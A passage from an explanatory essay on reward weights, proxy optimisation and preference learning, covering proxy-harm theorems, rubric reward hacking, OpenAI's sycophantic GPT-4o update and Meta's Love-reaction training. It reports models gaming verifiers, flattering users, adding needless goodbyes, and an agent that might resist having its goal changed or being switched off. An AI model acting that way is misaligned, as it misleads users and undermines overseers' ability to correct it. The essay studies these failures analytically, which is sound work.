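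Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Its β allows for careless designers but not for those who consistently err in one direction, such as someone who forgets that the Doom agent divides health by 30 and so undervalues health every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they use one simple model of error and propose studying systematic biases.

People may also judge a run by the quality of the robot's decisions rather than by the reward it earns. Suppose that in one clip, the can-collecting robot starts among three cans, picks up one and wanders off. In another, it starts in an empty corridor and drives straight towards the nearest can, but the clip ends before it arrives. The first clip earns more reward, but a person might well prefer the second because the robot wasted no opportunity. A method that assumes people compare clips by the number of cans collected would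 then infer that being in a corridor is valuable.

Earlier research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggests that judgements of short clips fit the second standard, regret, better than total reward. They therefore compare whole runs, where differences in the starting position matter less, although whole runs take longer to watch. They prove that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward produces a policy at least as good as the reference once training settles. The proof assumes error-free judgements based on regret, but their experiments used noisy simulated labels based on total reward, so their work doesn't settle which standard to use.

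Sometimes a person can't choose between two runs because one is faster and the other is safer. Researchers often discard such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that being unable to choose is informative because it shows where objectives conflict. They let the person answer that the first run is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable.

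### Choices that fit many goals

Even consistent, unbiased choices may not determine the weights. In the Doom example, the choice model predicts that a designer with the fighting goal would prefer A to B with 88% probability, and a designer with the pacifist goal would do so with 99.9% probability. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, learning that the designer prefers A lowers the probability of the fighting goal only from 50% to 47%.

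If the person also prefers one extra kill to doing nothing, the fighting goal rises to 71%. Well-chosen questions can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, as long as somebody can produce runs that rank differently under the remaining goals.

Other ambiguities remain however many questions the person answers. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the choice model as making the person more consistent, so a designer can't tell from the choices whether someone has strong preferences or answers carefully. This doesn't affect an agent that only needs to rank its options, but it matters when a designer wants to combine several people's weights, because more consistent people would seem to care more.

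Drago and colleagues show that the problem grows with the number of objectives when the method has to learn both the objectives and how they are combined. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between two runs across all objectives and on how unevenly those differences are spread. Suppose one run beats another by 3 on the first objective and ties on the other two, a difference of (3, 0, 0). A difference of (−1, 2, 2) has the same sum and the same spread. The first run is worse on one objective in the second case and on none in the first, yet a teacher's answers would have the same probabilities in both. The transformation that turns one difference into the other can be applied to every run at once, so further comparisons don't help tell the two cases apart.

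They prove that with two objectives, the answers determine everything except which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same answers perfectly. This result is specific to their model, but they suspect that four possible answers can never be enough to identify an unlimited number of objectives.

Despite this ambiguity, the sum of the objectives is always recoverable, so an agent that weights them equally will act correctly. Weights close to equal are also safe, because they still lead to a policy on the Pareto front of the true objectives. Problems arise when a user asks a three-objective agent for a lopsided trade-off, since the learned objectives may be mixtures of the real ones. A designer who already has separate measurements for health, ammunition and kills avoids this problem and has to infer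 only the weights.

### What caution costs

If the weights remain uncertain, worst-case planning protects the agent from disasters but also keeps it away from unfamiliar benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the tables above, if the unfamiliar cells were gold with a true weight of 5, the robot would still take the detour and score −7 instead of 8.

An agent in a complicated world will often meet something new, so being cautious about everything unfamiliar could make it nearly useless. One of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure, which would be more dangerous for a car on a motorway than for a robot on a lawn.

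They prefer to have the agent ask a person. Asking whether the robot should cross the new terrain would settle the matter, and the posterior can be used to choose which questions are worth a person's time. This works only if someone is available and the agent can wait. Another option is to be pessimistic about fewer possibilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents against a set of plausible rewards, limited to those that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one. The designers then have to decide how much correlation is enough, and a looser requirement gives more protection but makes the agent more cautious.

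### Doubt needs something to attach to

The lava robot could be cautious because its measurements distinguished lava from dirt. In the version with 50 raw numbers, the designer had never thought of lava, but lava still produced different numbers. This is an advantage of giving an agent more information than its designer used to write the goal.

A classifier that labels lava as "target" removes that difference. Every candidate goal then gives the lava cell the same reward as a real target, so the robot has no reason to hesitate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a related problem with terrain encoded as red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of the three colours is likely to express the real preferences, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a goal that isn't among the candidates.

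Comparisons don't solve this problem. Suppose people consistently prefer runs in which the robot spares a vase, but none of the measurements registers the vase. If two runs differ only in whether the vase survives, their scores are equal under all possible weights, so the choice model will give each run a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons it is trained on. If sparing the vase also takes longer, the method may learn to reward slowness instead. The agent could then still break the vase whenever doing so improved something it does measure.

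## Outcomes that no weight covers

No weights can make a robot protect a vase that it doesn't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a worse case, in which measured and unmeasured outcomes compete for the same limited resource. An agent can then keep raising its score by taking resources from whatever its goal leaves out. They prove that, under certain conditions, the losses eventually outweigh the gains.

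### A recommender that tracks two things out of four

Their example is a system that chooses which content to show people. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system a proxy goal that covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with a proxy built from any other pair of attributes.

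For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement raises the total to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

### When optimisation must do harm

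The general model has any number of attributes and a proxy that covers only some of them. It makes these assumptions:

- True utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The attributes share a resource. A cost that is continuous and increases with every attribute must stay within a limit.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it covers.
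- The agent eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase a measured attribute, so the state would not be final.

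Reaching the minimum may be harmless, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every utility level u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. This condition is equivalent to the following result. For every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lowest possible value is below it, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. Since u can be any number, the result can be arbitrarily bad if the attribute can fall far enough.

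Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the condition. Suppose utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the cost of raising an attribute never gets close to zero. Then the condition holds if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

The recommender does not fully fit the theorem because its formula for attention use squares each attribute. A diversity of −3 would use as much attention as a diversity of 3, so the agent gains nothing by reducing diversity below zero, and the loss stops there.

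### Ten units of effort

Suppose a recommender has ten units of effort to divide among revenue, engagement and well-being, but its goal covers only revenue and engagement. The first unit spent on an attribute adds 0.5 to its value, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before, so an attribute with e units is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵉ. True utility is the sum of all three values.

| Effort on revenue, engagement, well-being | Measured score | True utility |
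|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6 (start) | 1.50 | 2.48 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| 3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓ | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 1.88 | 2.63 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The first shifts raise true utility because the system started with more effort on well-being than it needed. After the peak, true utility falls while the measured score continues to rise. Moving the last two units of effort away from well-being adds only 0.06 to the measured score and lowers well-being by 0.75.

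Better weights on the two measured attributes barely help. If the designers had mistakenly weighted revenue 16 times as heavily as engagement, the agent would spend 7 units on revenue and 3 on engagement, for a true utility of 1.87. Learning the correct, equal weights would raise this to 1.94. No positive weights on these two attributes can do better, because the agent would still spend nothing on well-being.

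Adding a measurement of well-being helps much more, even with a poor weight. With an eighth of the correct weight, the agent spends 1⅓ units on well-being and true utility is 2.50. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, imprecise weights also did less damage than missing measurements. But one thirty-second of the correct weight is too small to have any effect, and the agent again spends nothing on well-being.

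So far, well-being could not fall below zero. Suppose the system can push it below zero, for instance by promoting posts that make money by angering people, and that each unit of well-being removed this way frees another unit for revenue and engagement. If well-being can fall to −4 units, the measured score rises only from 1.94 to 1.98, but true utility drops to −13. At −6 units, the score is 1.99 and true utility is −61. The loss keeps growing without limit as well-being is allowed to fall further, as the theorem describes.

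### How far the theorem applies

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only what would happen if an omitted attribute could fall far enough. In a real case, the attribute may reach its minimum before its fall does much harm. The result also depends on the starting point. If the recommender had started with 9 units on well-being and half a unit on each of the others, true utility would have been 1.58, and fully optimising the proxy would have raised it to 1.94.

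The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a floor. Neth considers this implausible, because optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. An agent that fully optimises the proxy must then make things worse. The recommender that starts with 2, 2 and 6 units meets this condition, because without any effort on well-being it can achieve at most 1.94, less than the 2.48 it started with.

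Actual Balance is easier to check against a real situation because it only requires comparing the present with states where the omitted attribute is at its minimum. Like the original theorem, though, it does not show how long the harm will take to appear. An agent that stops training early or is not very capable may never cause that harm.

Some danger would remain even if a proxy measured everything people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people would. If the range of possible outcomes is bounded, such a proxy can lead to any outcome on the Pareto front, including the one people like least. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction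 completely to serve more meals. They prove that such proxies exist, but acknowledge that they do not prove training is likely to produce one.

In the ten-unit example, the agent pursued only its measured score. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent that has also partly adopted its designers' real goals still never allocates more than the ideal amount to an unmeasured attribute, and usually allocates less. If the recommender's objective is seven eighths measured score and one eighth real goals, it behaves as if well-being had a weight of one eighth, which gives the true utility of 2.50 found above.

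Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because designers have to check how the tools work together as well as how each works alone. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Their argument is plausible if many pairs interact, but they report no experiment. They also dismiss using a single overall score, arguing that it can control only one dimension of quality. That does not follow, because true utility is a single number and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing. The difficulty is making the score respond to everything that matters.

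### Limiting side effects or revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is an agent that keeps every omitted attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided that the proxy values the measured attributes correctly. In the ten-unit example, this protects well-being but prevents any improvement, because the agent has to leave 6 units in well-being and has already divided the other 4 in the best way. The remedy also works only if the agent can avoid changing things that nobody has listed, which they expect to remain hard to do reliably.

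The second remedy lets a person revise the proxy as the system runs. At regular intervals, the person looks at the current state and keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, only switching the agent off immediately guarantees no loss, because the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the measured ones.

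The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the resource would add the most to true utility. At the start of the ten-unit example, one more unit would add 0.125 to revenue or engagement but less than 0.01 to well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. When all three have 3⅓ units, their sensitivities are equal and true utility is 2.70, the highest possible, so the person should stop the agent.

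In larger problems, this procedure can run out of guaranteed improvements before it reaches the best state. In theory, combining the two remedies solves this if returns diminish suitably. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant.

Neth points out that people would need to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those designers left out because they could not measure them. If people had that information, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding version, in which people only have to notice when things are getting worse overall and stop the agent. This avoids prolonged harm but does not guarantee the best result or even an improvement.

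Even that can be difficult, because harm to a community may appear months after the change that caused it, or may have a different cause. The measured score does not help, since in the ten-unit example it keeps rising after the peak. People also have to act faster than the agent does damage, and the agent must not prevent them from changing its goal or switching it off. An agent trained on a fixed score may have a reason to interfere, just as the survival agent had a reason to avoid options that ended its episode early.

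Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a briefly specified proxy can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the ten-unit example, an agent that could move only two units away from well-being would raise true utility from 2.48 to 2.69. But choosing that limit in advance requires some idea of how much well-being the system can spare.

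### Missing and corrupted measurements

A measurement can be missing, or it can be corrupted, meaning that it no longer tracks what it stood for. If a recommender has no measure of well-being, its designers need to add one. They need a better survey if they already have a survey score but it rises because the system shows the survey only to contented users. Lowering the weight on that score may limit the damage until they have a better one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for both faults in language models trained on rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for a good answer. During training, a second model called the verifier decides which criteria each answer meets. To detect corruption, the researchers compared the verifier's decisions with those of three stronger models using the same rubric. With a weak verifier,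 the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The better verifier did not fix what the rubrics left out. Judge models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including things, which encouraged long answers full of claims. Their evidence is correlational, and the verdicts on overall quality came from other language models.

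Changing what the reward measures seems to help. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares rewards for covering the rubric with a reward based on precision. On a seven-point scale, the precision-trained model scored 2.64 points higher for conciseness and 0.76 higher for factual correctness, with almost the same completeness. Its safety score was 1.67 points higher, and also higher than before training, although the reward did not cover safety. Unmeasured qualities can therefore improve along with measured ones, a possibility that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model largely excludes by making every attribute draw on the same resource.

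Designers may also be able to use people's overall preferences to discover what a reward is missing. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total rubric score rose. Their method looks for criteria that overall preferences reflect but the rubric omits, then adds them to the reward. In the vase example, it would use people's preference for an intact vase to create a new measurement, whereas inverse reward design would only reconsider the weights on the existing ones. Across chat, science and medical tasks, the method generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or simply combining several. But it can recover only what affects the judges' preferences, so it would probably miss an error they cannot spot or a harm that appears after they choose.

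## Weights on reward signals in language model training

Chatbot developers also combine several scores into a weighted sum. In a common form of training, a language model writes several answers to each practice prompt. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict how a judge would rate an answer, score each finished answer for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and likely user approval. The training program then adjusts the language model to make answers with high weighted sums more likely and answers with low ones less likely.

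The Doom agent applied its weights to predictions each time it chose an action. Developers usually apply a chatbot's reward weights only during training, to answers the chatbot has already written. The finished model has learned habits that earned high total rewards, but it doesn't contain the reward weights, so nobody can read or adjust them in the model. To change one, a developer has to train the model again, as with the can-collecting robot.

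### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

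OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was published on April 29 and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account, from May 2, describes the training. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

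OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This can happen even if nobody lowers the weight on the primary signal. Suppose that signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the total by 0.2 points towards the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.1 after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after both. That would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

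But OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It is well placed to know that the update added a rating signal and that the model became more sycophantic, but neither account shows that the signal caused the increase in sycophancy. Showing that would require a comparison with a version trained the same way without the signal, and OpenAI doesn't report one. It also doesn't publish the weights on the reward signals or say what the primary signal measures. It says it has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

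The two accounts also differ slightly on the ratings. The first presents learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second says the update introduced them as an additional reward signal. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but neither account explains this. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second account identifies a plausible fault and gives a clear timeline, but it doesn't show that removing the suspected fault fixes the problem.

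The testing failure is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

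The user trial was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, approval in the trial would have risen too. The testers' unease was a less precise signal, but it wasn't a measure of the approval that training was increasing.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, offer some updates to volunteers first, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI detects bad results. OpenAI does not say in either account that it would drop the rating signal or how it would choose the signal's weight.

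### A published test of a similar signal

Meta has published weights for a comparable signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted "Love" reactions. A "Love" reaction is a heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. They then tested each version on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

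| Version | Weights (helpfulness, safety, Love) | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version. Helpfulness scores also fell, and safety scores dropped in both versions trained on Love reactions. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, which describes the moderate version better than the aggressive one.

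People often send a heart (a Love reaction) at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Of the two versions trained on Love reactions, the aggressive one learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and took a more cheerful tone. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

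This supports part of OpenAI's explanation. In one real system, adding a signal for user approval made a model more eager to please and less helpful, even though the other weights stayed the same. But Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their results can't show what happened to GPT-4o. The benefit was also small in absolute terms. About one message in a thousand received a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

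Each of Meta's reward models scored answers to its own set of prompts, and the weights controlled the balance between these tasks, so the training wasn't quite a simple weighted sum. An answer in the Love task may therefore have had no helpfulness score to offset any reward for an unnecessary goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high.

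They also found that, across ten earlier models, their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of Love reactions in user tests. They recommend using the reward model to screen new releases, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential because even a reward model that predicts approval perfectly can give higher scores to models that flatter users.

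### Why the written weights may not be the effective ones

Training often changes the scale of the scores after adding them up. In a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the program compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (total − average total in the group) / standard deviation of the totals

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding an answer's rewards together before rescaling them can discard information. Suppose a group contains two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If the first fails both checks and the second passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second passes both, the advantages are the same. The paper's method rescales each reward separately before adding the results, so passing both checks gives an advantage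 of 1.41.

Separate rescaling also affects what the weights mean. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses the same method to train a model that turns music into programs, points out that a reward with a large spread can dominate other rewards even when those have substantial weights. Suppose correctness is scored 1 or 0, and correctness and politeness each have a weight of 1. A correct answer that scores 0.70 for politeness totals 1.70, while a wrong answer that scores 0.75 for politeness totals 0.75. The weight on politeness would have to exceed 20 to reverse the ranking.

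The Doom agent's designers handled a similar problem with units by dividing health and ammunition by fixed numbers. In language model training, the spread of a reward signal depends on the model's own answers and changes as the model learns, so the influence of a fixed weight can change during training.

Rescaling each reward stops the drift but can exaggerate small differences. In a group with just those two answers, one correct and the other slightly more polite, the better answer on each measure would get 0.71 and the other −0.71. With equal weights the answers would tie, so a slight difference in politeness would count as much as being right. Designers who want correctness to count for more would have to give it a larger weight.

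A weight can also have little effect because one objective is much easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, or word fragments. In one model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. In a larger model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long. Lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased the number.

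Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On a set of competition problems, accuracy was 55.4% before training, 53.1% with the ordinary length reward and 57.7% with the conditional one. The share of answers that were too long was 85.6%, 0.2% and 12.3%, respectively. With the conditional reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers, so designers could again use the weight to control length. The condition also expresses the designers' priority more directly, because a short wrong answer no longer receives any reward.

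### Letting training choose the weights

Designers can also have a system learn the weights. An early example is ArmoRM (2024), a reward model that scores an answer on several qualities. A small gating network sets the weight of each quality based on the prompt. For instance, it can give more weight to safety for a question about explosives and to accuracy for a question about history. This resembles the goal network in Doom, but ArmoRM's weights are used to judge an answer, and its gating network learns from people's comparisons.

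Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, instead adjust training according to the model's progress. They test two methods aimed at making answers to mathematics problems accurate, concise and clear.

The hypervolume method starts with weights chosen by a person. After each training step, the program tests the model on separate problems and checks whether its results add to the hypervolume reached so far. It then multiplies the rewards in the next step by

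0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase in hypervolume)

Tanh is 0 when there is no increase and approaches 1 for large increases, so the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 2. A step that widens the range of attainable trade-offs increases the rewards in the next step.

The method multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it preserves the designer's proportions and the ranking of answers. It mostly changes how strongly the model learns from a step. In GRPO, even this effect should be very small, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by a whole group, unless the training program omits that division or adds other terms to the reward.

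Lu and colleagues tested the method with three training algorithms, including GRPO, and three sets of weights. The method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and had mixed results in the rest. For one algorithm, they trained three times and reported the run that improved fastest, which makes small differences harder to trust.

Their fixed-weight results also show that the weights gave little control. With GRPO, accuracy was 83.2% when half the weight was on accuracy and 83.7% when only a quarter was.

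### Following the gradients

The second method does change the proportions. It begins with equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. For each objective, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model to improve that objective and how strongly it responds.
2. Calculate each objective's influence by comparing its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. Influence is high if the objective responds strongly and if improving it also improves the others.
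3. Multiply each weight by exp(c × influence), where c sets the speed of change.
4. Divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to one, then train on the new weighted total.

Suppose the model has two adjustable numbers and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (0, −1) for conciseness. Their sum is (3, 0). Multiplying each gradient's entries by the matching entries of the sum and adding the products gives influences of 6, 3 and 0. With c at 0.1, the weights move from one third each to about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24.

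The experiments followed a similar pattern. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. Lu and colleagues explain that the model quickly learned to be concise but needed continued training to become more accurate. The table shows average results with GRPO. Of the three sets of fixed weights, one emphasised accuracy, one weighted the objectives equally, and one emphasised conciseness and clarity.

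| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, accuracy emphasised | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, conciseness and clarity emphasised | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Same as above, with the hypervolume experiment's settings | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Under the same training settings, the gradient method equalled or beat every set of fixed weights on all three objectives. Unlike the settings in the hypervolume experiment, these gradually reduced the learning rate and practically removed a limit on the size of each update. With the hypervolume experiment's settings, ordinary fixed weights did almost as well as the gradient method (last row). Much of the gradient method's apparent advantage may therefore come from settings that suited fixed weights badly.

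The method reached its best results in about 63 training steps on average, compared with 70 for fixed weights, but each step takes more computation. A full run took 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method on the same number of processors.

### Adaptive priorities for images

*APEX* (2026) uses changing reward weights to train Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. Its four rewards measure whether writing in the image is legible, how much people would probably prefer the image, how few visual defects it has and how attractive it is. With fixed equal weights, legibility dominated training because its scores varied much more than the others. Legibility stopped improving partway through training but continued to dominate, and attractiveness hardly improved.

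APEX rescales each reward separately, combines the results using its current weights and rescales the total. The weights depend on a priority for each objective:

priority = share of total gradient size × conflict factor × need factor

The conflict factor is 1 if improving the objective doesn't work against the others, and falls towards 0 as conflict increases. The need factor rises from 1 towards 2 as the current score falls further below a target. A softmax function converts the priorities into positive weights that sum to 1.

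Suppose legibility accounts for half the total gradient size, has a conflict factor of 0.8 and is 10% below its target. Its priority is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.44. If attractiveness accounts for a tenth of the total, has no conflict and is 15% below its target, its priority is 0.1 × 1 × 1.15 = 0.115. Legibility then gets about 1.4 times as much weight, although its gradient is five times as large. The conflict and need factors also help keep training stable, since a version that used only gradient size sometimes changed the model too abruptly.

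| Model | Legibility | Predicted preference | Freedom from defects | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX reduced legibility somewhat but improved the other three scores. These results come from single training runs, and they don't show how much the changing weights contributed. Changing the weights without rescaling left the three visual scores nearly flat, but the experiments didn't test rescaling with fixed weights. Since APEX's weights tend to stay fairly close together, rescaling might account for most of the benefit. Removing any one of the three priority factors reduced hypervolume by 10 to 15%, also in single runs.

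### Training criteria and designers' priorities

It is reasonable to change the weights during training. Some objectives reach their limit early, and training on them further wastes effort that could improve others. Fixed weights also can't reach every worthwhile trade-off, and the experiments with GRPO show that they may not produce the priorities the designer specified. Adjusting the weights automatically spares developers much of the trial and error of finding ones that work.

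It doesn't matter that a training rule chose the weights if the resulting model is at least as good on every objective and better on one, because everyone who values the measured objectives would prefer that model. The gradient method met this standard in the GRPO comparison under matching settings.

The choice between APEX and fixed weights depends on which qualities matter most. A poster designer may prefer fixed weights, which scored 0.88 for legibility against APEX's 0.83 and so produce fewer spelling mistakes. APEX's hypervolume was 10.9 times as high, but that doesn't settle the choice. With one finished model per method, hypervolume is the product of the model's four improvements, after each is put on a common scale. APEX improved attractiveness by 0.53, compared with 0.12 for fixed weights, which alone multiplies its hypervolume by 4.4. Its smaller gain in legibility reduces hypervolume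 by only a sixth. Nobody checked whether the people who would use the images value these changes in the same proportions.

The gradient method also has a built-in goal. In Lu and colleagues' derivation, each update is meant to maximize the plain sum of all objectives after the next step. That sum is an outer score that counts accuracy, conciseness and clarity equally. Lu and colleagues present the method for cases where nobody has specified any preferences, but it replaces one set of human priorities with an equal weighting that is easy to overlook.

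A designer who cares three times as much about accuracy could fix this fairly simply by counting it three times in the outer score and letting the method choose the training weights that best serve that goal. The derivation works the same way with unequal priorities, although Lu and colleagues don't test this. This would separate the weights that describe the designer's aim from the weights that achieve it, which were not the same in Doom.

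Adjusting the weights would not correct a poor measurement. The clarity reward in these experiments checks for explicit steps by looking for words such as "first" and "second", so a confused answer that contains them can score higher than a clear answer that doesn't. Gradients give only the direction that raises the score, so they can't be used to detect that the score has stopped tracking clarity.

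Using gradients to set the weights could also weaken a safeguard that is working. Suppose nearly all of a model's answers are already safe. The model then has little to learn from the safety reward, so the gradient for that reward is close to zero and its weight stays the same. If there are two other rewards, and their weights start equal to the safety weight but grow by 10% per step, safety's share of the total weight falls from a third to about 7% after 20 steps. The gradient would return if the model began to give unsafe answers, but the weight would have to recover from that low level.

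This example is invented, and none of these experiments tests it. APEX would be less vulnerable because it recalculates its weights from current priorities and keeps any weight from exceeding another by more than a factor of about 7.4. But in OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, one reward signal was valuable because it restrained an unwanted behaviour. A rule that moves effort to where scores can still improve does not directly account for that value.

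These methods also help least when objectives truly conflict. Lu and colleagues report that two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, became less accurate whenever their answers became shorter, and that changing the weights brought limited gains. They leave to future work the question of which objective should come first in such cases, but a designer has to answer it whatever the training method.

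### Weights that users set

Developers could leave some of these choices to the people who use the model. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work that gives a language model the weights as an input during training, like the weight-conditioned agents in games, or combines models trained for different objectives. A user can then ask for shorter or more detailed answers without anyone retraining the model, which helps when people reasonably want different things. OpenAI similarly concluded from the GPT-4o update that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. It planned to offer a choice of personalities and let people adjust the model through real-time feedback, though it didn't describe these as weights.

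User-set weights still depend on the developer's choice of scores. If the clarity score rewards words such as "first", raising its weight produces more of those words. If no score covers sycophancy, users have no weight to lower for it. Developers would also need to test that the model responds properly to the weight on each objective, since the Snake agent ate fewer remains as the weight on them rose.

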